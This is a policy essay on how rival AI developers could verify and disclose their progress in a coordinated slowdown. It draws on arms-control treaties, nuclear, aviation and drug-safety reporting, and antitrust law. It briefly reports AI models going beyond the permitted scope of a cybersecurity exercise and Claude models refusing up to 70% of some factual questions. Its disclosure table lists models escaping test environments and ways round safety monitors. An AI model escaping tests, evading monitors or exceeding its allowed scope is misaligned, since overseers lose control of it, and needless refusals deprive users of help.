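Members of the Open Skies Treaty allowed one another to fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over their whole territory, with 72 hours' notice. They completed more than 1,500 flights. Any member could obtain the images, so countries without spy satellites could study the same images from these flights as the United States. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia, and the United States left the treaty in November 2020, partly for that reason. Russia left a year later.

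The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to the situation of AI companies because it covers private industry. Chemical plants that make or use listed substances above certain amounts submit declarations to their governments. The governments pass these to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which can send inspectors. Members also declared their weapons when they joined. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes.

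Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients. Other countries removed and destroyed them under OPCW supervision. But OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in March 2017. The OPCW had confirmed that the declared stocks were destroyed, but not that the declaration was complete.

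Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, even over Syria's suspected violations. Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing, or that the other side would demand one in return. AI companies could have the same fears, so an agreement among them should include some random inspections that nobody has to request.

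### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It bans biological weapons, but its members never agreed on declarations that inspectors could check. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973 that appeared to develop medicines and vaccines. The equipment in its laboratories looked much like a pharmaceutical company's. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause but could not inspect the site.

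In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange reports on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and they later added vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. The reports are due each April and go to a UN office in Geneva, which doesn't check them. The Soviet Union filed reports from the start without revealing its weapons programme. About two in five members reported in the late 2010s and a little over half in the early 2020s. A missing report is weak evidence that a government is hiding something, because many governments with nothing to hide also fail to send one.

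Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat laboratory director who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts concealed much of the work. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Russia then agreed to further visits with the United States and Britain, but these stopped within a few years, partly because of disputes over access to military sites.

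This history is discouraging for anyone relying on whistleblowers. By common estimates, at least 30,000 people worked in the Soviet programme, yet it continued for more than 15 years before a senior insider exposed it. If one person in 30,000 reports a secret project, a rate of about 0.003%, an AI project with 287 staff would have a 1% chance of exposure. The earlier calculation, which assumed that each person had a 1% chance of reporting it, gave 94%. The Soviet rate is too pessimistic for an American company, whose employees can resign and talk to journalists. Many Biopreparat workers also knew only their own part of the programme. But the comparison is still a reason to expect that whistleblowers may not expose secret projects in authoritarian states.

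In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats but would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. AI companies may raise the same objections to inspections.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq secretly worked on a nuclear bomb while inspectors were regularly in the country. As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors checked that none was missing. Some of the secret work took place in buildings next to the ones they visited. The programme was discovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors gained much wider access.

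The inspectors had mostly kept to declared material because governments had designed the system that way. Baker gives several explanations proposed by experts. Negotiators in the early 1970s expected intelligence agencies to find secret facilities, thought few countries could build them, and considered wide access for inspectors politically unacceptable. The IAEA also lacked good methods for finding such facilities. Iran, Libya and Syria later built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement, and routine inspections missed those too.

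After 1991 the IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement. Countries that sign it must declare more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, research that uses no nuclear material, and other buildings at nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some restrictions, take samples almost anywhere in the country.

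Baker found only one country, Iran, that had apparently pursued a weapon with the protocol in force. Inspectors detected undeclared nuclear activities there but did not learn the details. This record is promising but short. The IAEA still relies heavily on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look, and it is slow to rule out secret work. For 2021, it had not finished assessing 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements for undeclared activity.

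Extending the rules was also slow. The IAEA could adopt some changes by majority vote, but each national government had to ratify the wider inspections separately. An AI agreement should therefore include the right to visit undeclared data centres from the start, even if it covers only declared ones at first, because participants may refuse to add that right once they have something to hide.

### Warheads, chips and training runs

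Missiles are much easier to count than training runs. A missile usually stays in service for years, so inspectors who miss it in March may find it in September. A 90-day training run could start and finish between two of New START's six-monthly data exchanges. INF inspectors could also watch a crew destroy a missile, but a developer can copy a model file, so no inspector can confirm that every copy has been deleted.

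Limits on AI would also become outdated faster than fixed limits on warheads, which can remain meaningful for decades. As training methods improved, a fixed limit on compute would restrict AI capabilities less and less.

Governments own the nuclear missiles covered by their treaties, whereas private companies own most frontier AI models and earn money from the chips that an agreement would restrict. Inspectors can enter private chemical plants and civilian nuclear sites, but only because governments made treaties and passed laws to enforce them, and a voluntary agreement among companies would have neither.

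*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong argument against treaties that require models to be safe. It matters less for a slowdown, which can limit computing power instead.

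Chips and data centres are physical, so inspectors can count them. IAEA inspectors mainly track the uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs, since they could never track every bomb design. Baker argues that inspectors could track specialised AI chips in the same way, and that most of the foreseeable problems would then be no worse than those that governments overcame in nuclear arms control. This depends on first developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on setting up an early, incomplete inspection system that governments can quickly extend.

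The comparison with uranium is useful for finding hidden chips but less so for checking declared ones. If a government takes plutonium from a declared store to make a bomb, the store contains less plutonium, but a chip used for a secret training run stays in its rack. Inspectors therefore have to check how the chips are used over time as well as count them, and nuclear treaties offer little experience of that.

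AI research is more like biology. A new algorithm, like a bacterial culture, takes up little space, is easy to copy, and can come from a laboratory that also does permitted work. The Soviet biological programme is therefore a better guide to limits on research than the success of nuclear inspections, which is a reasonable guide to limits on large training runs.

### Which practices would transfer

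New START's combination of a full database and prompt notices of changes would suit chips well. Manufacturers could report each shipment by serial number before it left the factory, as Russia did with missiles. Inspectors could also adapt the Type One inspection. A developer would declare figures for all its large training runs, and inspectors would choose one run to examine, with the model's design hidden as far as possible.

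The IAEA usually inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a country could turn it into a weapon. AI inspectors could set their schedule the same way. A 90-day training run would require checks at least monthly, and more often as training became more efficient. The IAEA also makes some plants hold certain deliveries for a fixed time so that inspectors can arrive unannounced. A developer could similarly hold a finished model before using it in research, which would fit the waiting period Amodei proposed.

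The IAEA can report a country when it cannot verify compliance, even without proof that the country diverted nuclear material. In practice, it often waits for clearer evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Without such a rule, a developer could hide a serious breach behind a minor dispute about access.

The leading AI companies could also accept inspections before asking others to. When countries without nuclear weapons worried that safeguards would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, the nuclear powers volunteered to accept inspections of their own civilian plants. The IAEA's record may reassure companies worried about leaks. In 1998 the agency reported no substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970, though that was its own account.

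Satellite monitoring alone, as in SALT I, would not be enough for training runs, and verified destruction would not work for models. Reports every six months would be too infrequent. Voluntary, unchecked reports, like those under the Biological Weapons Convention, would provide little assurance about a developer with a strong reason to cheat. Even well-checked reports could stop because of an unrelated dispute, as they did under New START in 2023, so each developer would need to decide in advance how long it would keep to a slowdown without receiving reports.

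## How nuclear power, aviation and drug companies share safety information

Private competitors also reveal facts they would rather hide. Nuclear operators report equipment failures, airline pilots report their own mistakes, and drug companies report cases in which their products may have harmed patients. Most of these reports concern hazards, but AI developers slowing down together would need figures on how fast each of them is developing its next model.

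| Scheme | Who receives the information | What stays confidential | Who can punish silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO (American nuclear plants, 1979) | INPO and its members, with part going to the regulator and insurer | Each plant's evaluation | Fellow executives, the insurer and the regulator |
| WANO (nuclear plants worldwide, 1989) | Regional centres and members | Reviews of each plant | Mainly fellow members |
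| Aviation Safety Reporting System (1976) | NASA, which publishes reports without names | Who sent the report | Nobody |
| Pooled flight data (2007) | MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation | Which airline supplied each record | Nobody |
| Reports of harm from drugs | Drug regulators | Patients' identities | Regulators and courts |
| Registration of drug trials | The public | Manufacturing methods, and some results for a time | Regulators, medical journals and funders |

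### INPO's private grades

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It reported that teams of about 20 people inspected each site for two weeks every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit.

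INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every site's grade. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10–15% received a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

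The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. The plants' owners insure one another through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which can see the grades and charges less for plants with better ones. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably risk losing its cover, but no utility had tried to leave. INPO can also suspend a member, but according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), it had never needed to.

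But peer pressure can be slow. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The plant kept running until 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered it to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's criticism had a lot of influence after the regulator closed the plant, but it had not been enough to get the problems fixed before then.

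Between inspections, members send INPO monthly operating data and reports of mishaps. Deadlines range from six business days for the most urgent reports to 90 days for routine ones, according to the section on INPO in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026). INPO looks for patterns and sends warnings to all members, who must act on the most serious ones. It also gives the NRC some of the data. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules without reporting it, it must make sure the NRC finds out.

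Other members do not see a plant's detailed evaluation. INPO considers this privacy essential because staff would be less frank if outsiders could read what they said. Members may use the shared information to improve their plants but not to gain a competitive advantage. They don't share data on power markets, the kind of commercial information that most resembles an AI company's training plans.

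INPO's member plants became much more reliable. In the early 1980s, a typical American plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. INPO attributed the improvement to the industry's efforts and its own support. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and found that its work reduced unexpected shutdowns. That is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but nobody could observe how the same plants would have performed without INPO.

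The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid down to a thin steel lining. INPO had been evaluating American plants for two decades by then. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an organisation paid by the industry can be impartial.

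### WANO after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 convinced nuclear operators that an accident in one country could harm them all. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989, during the Cold War. According to WANO, it now has more than 125 members, which operate over 460 reactors, and its first peer review took place in 1992 at the Paks plant in Hungary. In these reviews, experts from other companies visit a plant and discuss its weaknesses with the staff. Members also share operating experience through an online database. World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* describes a strict code of confidentiality covering both the reviews and the shared information.

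WANO has continued through serious political conflict, but with some difficulty. Gallier (2026) reports in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* that several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. American export controls have also reduced what INPO can send to WANO. Even so, INPO staff visit a Chinese plant with a new type of reactor several times a year.

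The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has less power over its members than the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because no single regulator backs it and no single insurer covers all its members. The evidence that it works is also weaker. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member when a tsunami caused three meltdowns there in 2011. WANO then set up a commission of 14 executives, which recommended changes to strengthen the organisation.

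### Aviation's protected reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. It chose NASA to run the system because pilots feared that the FAA would punish them for what they reported. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of a mistake or hazard, and NASA removes the names before publishing it. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover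 accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. The system has received more than two million reports.

Airlines later added programmes in which employees report errors to a committee with representatives from the company, the FAA and usually a union. Many airlines also analyse data from their aircraft's recorders to find, for example, landings that were too fast. Since 2007, most American airlines have pooled such data at MITRE, which removes the airlines' names. An airline can compare its record with the industry average but cannot see another airline's figures. Pooling data this way helps find common hazards, but in a slowdown it would have the same weakness as the combined compute totals discussed earlier, because developers could not see each other's figures.

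The US government and the aviation industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s. The team uses accident and incident data to choose safety measures, which its members adopt voluntarily. It aimed to reduce the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80% in ten years and reported a fall of 83%.

It is hard to tell how much of that fall came from sharing data. New warning systems helped prevent collisions with other aircraft and with the ground, and airlines replaced old planes. Safety had also been improving for decades. The National Commission reported that major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew ten- to twentyfold. The accident rate per flight had therefore fallen by about 97% or more before the safety team existed. Recent accidents are also so few that a good record may partly be luck.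 If the true risk implies an average of two fatal accidents in five years, there is still a 14% chance of having none.

Shared data did not prevent the collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. Investigators then found more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and a commercial plane had come close to each other near the airport, including 85 that were especially close. These occasions were on record before the crash, but nobody had acted on them in time.

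Airline reports also contain little about a manufacturer's new designs. The National Commission praised a system in which some employees of Boeing and other manufacturers approve technical data for the FAA. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA about the plane's flight-control software. This is a concern for AI because the facts needed for a slowdown are also known mainly to the company developing the product.

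### Drug companies and the results they withheld

American law requires a drug company to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning about a serious and unexpected reaction to a drug on the market. Other drug regulators have similar rules. Doctors and patients can report reactions too, but in the United States they generally do not have to. The FDA publishes the reports without patients' names, so competitors can see which problems people have linked to a drug.

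Late and missing reports are common. A 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that, over the previous decade, companies had sent about 10% of their urgent reports to the FDA late. A review of 37 studies from several countries estimated that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported, mostly because doctors and patients had not told anyone. The reports are still useful. A study of 462 drugs withdrawn from sale between 1953 and 2013 found that reports about individual patients were part of the evidence in 71% of cases.

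Trial registration addresses a different problem, which is that a company can publish its successes and leave out its failures. A 2008 study compared published antidepressant trials with the FDA's own records. About 94% of the published trials appeared positive, but the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials in its records positive. Most doctors did not know about the failures that the FDA had on record.

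Medical journal editors forced the first big change by announcing that from September 2005 they would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose by 73%. A 2007 law then made registration compulsory for most drug trials after the earliest phase and required results within a year of a trial's completion, with some extensions. The register shows what a company is testing, on how many patients, and when the trial began and should end. It also keeps earlier versions of each entry, so anyone can see whether the company changed what it planned to measure.

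Compliance was poor even though the law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that only 41% of 4,209 trials had published their results on time, and 64% had published them at all. Companies did better than universities and hospitals. The FDA had not fined anyone by then, and it did not send its first formal notice of a violation until 2021.

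Registering trials in advance may have led researchers to report their results more honestly. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the American government's heart and lung institute. Before 2000, 57% reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register trials in advance, only 8% did. Better existing treatments, which were harder to beat, could also explain some of the drop, but its size suggests that researchers had less freedom to choose a flattering result once a trial was over.

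### When voluntary reporting is enough

Aviation's voluntary reporting works well for mistakes that only the person involved knows about. A legal duty to report them would be hard to enforce, while protection from punishment gives people a reason to speak. But nobody can calculate an accurate error rate from voluntary reports, because an airline that sends many may have more problems or just more honest employees. This is a serious weakness for an AI slowdown, which depends on complete reports.

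Companies are not legally required to belong to INPO, but members would find it very hard to leave. The National Commission contrasted it with a voluntary programme under which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the largest investment banks. The agency's chairman ended that programme during the financial crisis of 2008, calling it fundamentally flawed. The chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. The National Commission noted that executives put pressure on companies that did not comply, but a study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that early American members reduced their pollution more slowly than other companies.

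Mandatory disclosure works better when someone enforces it. Journals could easily refuse papers on unregistered trials, and registrations rose within months. The FDA could have imposed large fines for late results but did not, and most results were late. An agreement among AI companies should therefore include a penalty that someone will use, even if it is modest. It could also copy aviation's rule for honest mistakes. A developer that accidentally exceeded a compute limit and reported it within ten days might avoid a penalty, while one that hid the excess or exceeded the limit on purpose would not.

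### Sharing hazards and sharing pace

A company can gain from reporting a hazard to its competitors even if they never report any in return. Suppose that a nuclear accident at any company would cause each of the others a loss of 100, and that one company's report lowers the chance of an accident at a rival from 3% to 2%. The report then reduces the sender's expected loss by 1. If the embarrassment of reporting causes a loss of only 0.5, the company should send the report.

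An AI developer does not automatically benefit from disclosing how fast it is moving. If it reveals that its next model will be ready in March, other developers can plan their own releases around that date. It gains only if its rivals reveal something in return or slow down in response.

The benefit of reporting hazards is less certain in AI. Customers who lose confidence in one company's model can switch to another's, so a company's ordinary failures may help its competitors. A catastrophe would probably harm the whole industry, as Three Mile Island harmed nuclear power, so AI companies have the strongest shared interest in reports about failures that could lead to one.

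Existing utilities mostly operate established reactor designs, but companies developing new reactors compete to design better ones, so sharing information might reveal a future product. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier that these companies understandably wanted to protect their designs, and that INPO was preparing nondisclosure agreements so that they could talk. Secrecy is only part of the explanation, since some of the companies are years from operating a reactor and may see INPO as unnecessary bureaucracy. The National Commission expected similar problems in the oil industry, where drilling technology varies more and inspectors might see a company's trade secrets.

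AI disclosures include both kinds of information:

| AI disclosure | Closest counterpart | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes from a test environment | A near miss between aircraft | A warning, and a hint of how capable the model is |
| A way to get round a safety monitor | A fault in a reactor component | A chance to fix the same weakness |
| A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | A harmful reaction during a drug trial | Evidence that the capability is within reach |
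| The start of a large training run | The registration of a trial | A likely release date |
| Scores for an unreleased model | Early results for a new drug | The strength of the next product |
| Pretraining loss together with compute | A manufacturing process | The efficiency of the developer's methods |

Some AI companies already disclose incidents. OpenAI reported that British government testers had found 19 cases in which models went beyond the permitted scope of a cybersecurity exercise, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Rivals could also send incident reports directly to each other, removing names where necessary. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists incident reports separately from agreements to pause, which raise harder questions under competition law. Felstead found that the Frontier Model Forum had published very little about how its members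 share information.

Trial registration is the best precedent for disclosing the pace of development, because it makes drug companies reveal part of their timetable to competitors. They can tolerate this partly because patents stop rivals from copying a drug they read about. AI developers rely more on secrecy to protect their methods, so a public register of training runs would harm them more if it included technical details. Developers could instead register a run's planned compute, start date and expected end, then report the actual totals within a fixed time. The earliest drug trials are exempt from registration, and small AI experiments could be too, though this would leave the same gap in monitoring research.

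A private register would reveal still less. An auditor could hold the entries and tell the heads of all participating companies, in a meeting like INPO's, which companies had stayed within the limits. But AI companies have no shared insurer that could charge them more for a bad grade, and an insurer would care more about the chance of an accident than about the speed of research.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

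The nearest AI equivalent of a peer review took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested models including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*). Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards so that the other could examine its models more closely.

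Anthropic and OpenAI checked whether each other's models flattered users, helped with misuse, tried to preserve themselves or could undermine safety tests. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own or better. It found more worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for harmful help. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which made them less useful but led to fewer false answers. Each company let a direct competitor publish unflattering findings about products it was selling.

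Those products were already on the market, so neither company learned much about the other's progress. Felstead suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models because they feared attention from competition regulators. They also had a commercial reason, since testing an unreleased model would show a rival how good it was. If the companies repeat the exercise with internal models, outside evaluators should run the tests. The evaluators could tell both companies about any dangerous behaviour and keep the capability scores to themselves unless a model exceeded an agreed limit.

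## Keeping disclosure within competition law

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models only after releasing them, and fear of competition regulators may have been one reason. A slowdown would go much further, because rival companies would agree to hold back their next products and tell one another, directly or through an auditor, how far along those products were. An American court might condemn the agreement to slow down without hearing the reasons for it, but it would usually look at what the companies had disclosed before judging the disclosure. Developers can therefore disclose a fair amount under existing law, as long as they don't promise one another anything about pace.

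### Agreeing to slow

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they use two main tests. Under the per se rule, a few kinds of agreement between competitors are always illegal. Under the rule of reason, which covers most other agreements, the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The choice of test often decides the case, because companies cannot defend an agreement's purpose under the per se rule.

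Agreements to limit output usually fall under the per se rule. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause would look like such an agreement, because rivals would be promising one another to hold back their models.

The Supreme Court made an exception to the per se rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Court said such limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because teams cannot hold a contest without agreeing on some rules. The NCAA still lost because it could not show a competitive benefit that justified the limits. AI developers would find it harder to qualify for this exception, since each can build a model without its rivals' help.

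A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not justify the ban by arguing that competition in their profession was too dangerous.

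Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. Courts have also declined to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience of. The companies' best argument is probably that a short delay after a failed safety test produces a better product. Requiring such a delay resembles an ordinary safety standard, which courts often accept. A speed limit on all frontier models, including those that pass every test, looks much more like what the engineers wanted.

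An older case is uncomfortably close to the slowdown proposals. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing and accepted restrictions on sharing confidential research. Their alleged agreement would have made the air dirtier, while a slowdown is supposed to make AI safer, but both would harm competition by slowing innovation.

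### Exchanging information

A company can break the law by exchanging information with competitors even if they never agree on prices or output. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest price they had quoted to a particular customer. Together they supplied about 90% of the boxes in the south-eastern United States. The Supreme Court found that the exchange had kept prices from falling and held it illegal.

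Not every exchange has that effect. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), the Court had allowed a trade association to circulate average costs and past sales. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), it said that exchanging information is not illegal per se, and that the industry's structure and the nature of the information matter most. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a claim that 14 oil companies had held down salaries by sharing pay data. The court considered how concentrated the market was, how recent and specific the data were, and whether the public could see them. The companies had used a consultant to process the data, so using an intermediary does not by itself make an exchange lawful.

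Frontier AI does badly on most of these tests. The American agencies' 2023 merger guidelines measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. A market that scores over 1,800 counts as highly concentrated, and five companies of equal size would score 5 × 20² = 2,000. A slowdown also needs recent, confidential figures about each company.

Until 2023 the agencies offered a "safety zone" for some exchanges of information in health care, and other industries often followed its conditions. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be at least three months old. Each statistic had to combine data from at least five companies, with none accounting for more than 25% of it, and could not reveal any single company's figures. Like the late and combined totals discussed earlier, a statistic that met these conditions would be nearly useless for checking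 a slowdown.

Disclosure may be easier to defend because none of the figures is a price. A rival can already estimate a company's total chips, so confirming that number changes little. Launch dates and scores for unreleased models are riskier to share. A company that had planned to rush out a model in March might wait if it learned that its rival's training run would not finish until June. Supporters of a slowdown would welcome the delay, but a competition lawyer would call it evidence of harm. Felstead adds that a company testing a rival's unreleased model could infer such facts without being told.

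Legal caution has already limited less sensitive exchanges. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, about distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the output of another's. He said members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify it and had not discussed how to counter it. The article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating, so a clearer law might produce less cooperation than the article suggests.

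Public statements carry some risk too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, can challenge an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled such a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Valassis's chief executive had offered the company's only major rival a truce on prices during a public call with investors. Anthropic's June pledge to slow if others did was also public and conditional, but it concerned safety rather than prices and depended on verification systems that did not exist.

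### European law

Developers that sell in Europe must also comply with European competition law, and an American exemption would not protect them there. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and looser forms of coordination that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

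The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat some exchanges of information as restrictions "by object", which means the Commission need not prove any actual effect on competition. Examples include exchanges about current and future production capacity, and about future product features that matter to consumers. Planned compute could count as capacity, and scores for an unreleased model could reveal its features. European courts presume that a company uses what it learns from a competitor, even at a single meeting, unless it openly distances itself from the exchange.

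The guidelines are less strict about data that is old, aggregated or genuinely public. They suggest using an independent trustee, or a "clean team" of staff who see a competitor's data but take no part in commercial decisions. But a trustee can break competition law too. In 2015 the EU's highest court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings for a cartel of chemical companies, even though it sold no chemicals. An auditor that helped AI companies carry out an illegal slowdown could be liable in the same way.

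The European Commission has already punished companies for slowing innovation. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission treated the limit on technical development as a violation in itself, even though the companies had not fixed prices.

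European law allows safety arguments more clearly than *Professional Engineers* does. Under Article 101(3), companies can defend a restriction if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary, and leaves substantial competition. Under the 2023 guidelines, environmental and social benefits can count if they reach consumers in the affected market. An AI catastrophe would harm those consumers too, so a slowdown might meet the consumer-benefit condition. If every leading developer took part, it would be harder to prove that the slowdown was necessary and left enough competition.

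The EU's competition chief did not sound eager to accept such arguments in September 2026, when Law360 ran the headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. At the same time, a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

### Why a credible pause is easier to prosecute

Felstead applied American law to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

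| Version | Main legal question | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Did each company really decide alone? | Low |
| Pausing agreement | Is it a bare limit on output? | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Do the separate contracts add up to one agreement? | Lower, but still substantial |
| Required pausing | Did the companies do only what the law required? | Very low |

In the mutual-auditor version, each company signs a contract with the auditor, not with its rivals. But if one company fails a test, the others still have to stop work, so a court could see the contracts as a single agreement among the companies, made through the auditor. Felstead thinks independent auditors and objective tests would strengthen the case for using the rule of reason, because the companies could not choose when to restrict output.

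To make a pause credible, companies would commit to it, notify one another of failed tests, verify compliance and penalise anyone who broke the terms. As Felstead points out, the same steps would prove in court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be harder to prosecute, but it would also give the companies less reason to believe one another.

Verification creates more evidence for customers who sue the companies. Declarations showing that every company had slowed down would help these customers prove that the agreement had worked and therefore harmed them. Their lawyers could also demand an auditor's records, and a court would then have to decide how to protect secrets that the companies had refused to share with one another.

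### The lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four paying AI subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his pacing plan (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Their only claim is that the companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and are seeking triple damages and an order against the agreement.

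Much of the complaint's evidence is public, namely Amodei's essay and the other company heads' replies to it. The complaint also alleges that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July. According to the complaint, OpenAI's global policy chief confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working together for several weeks.

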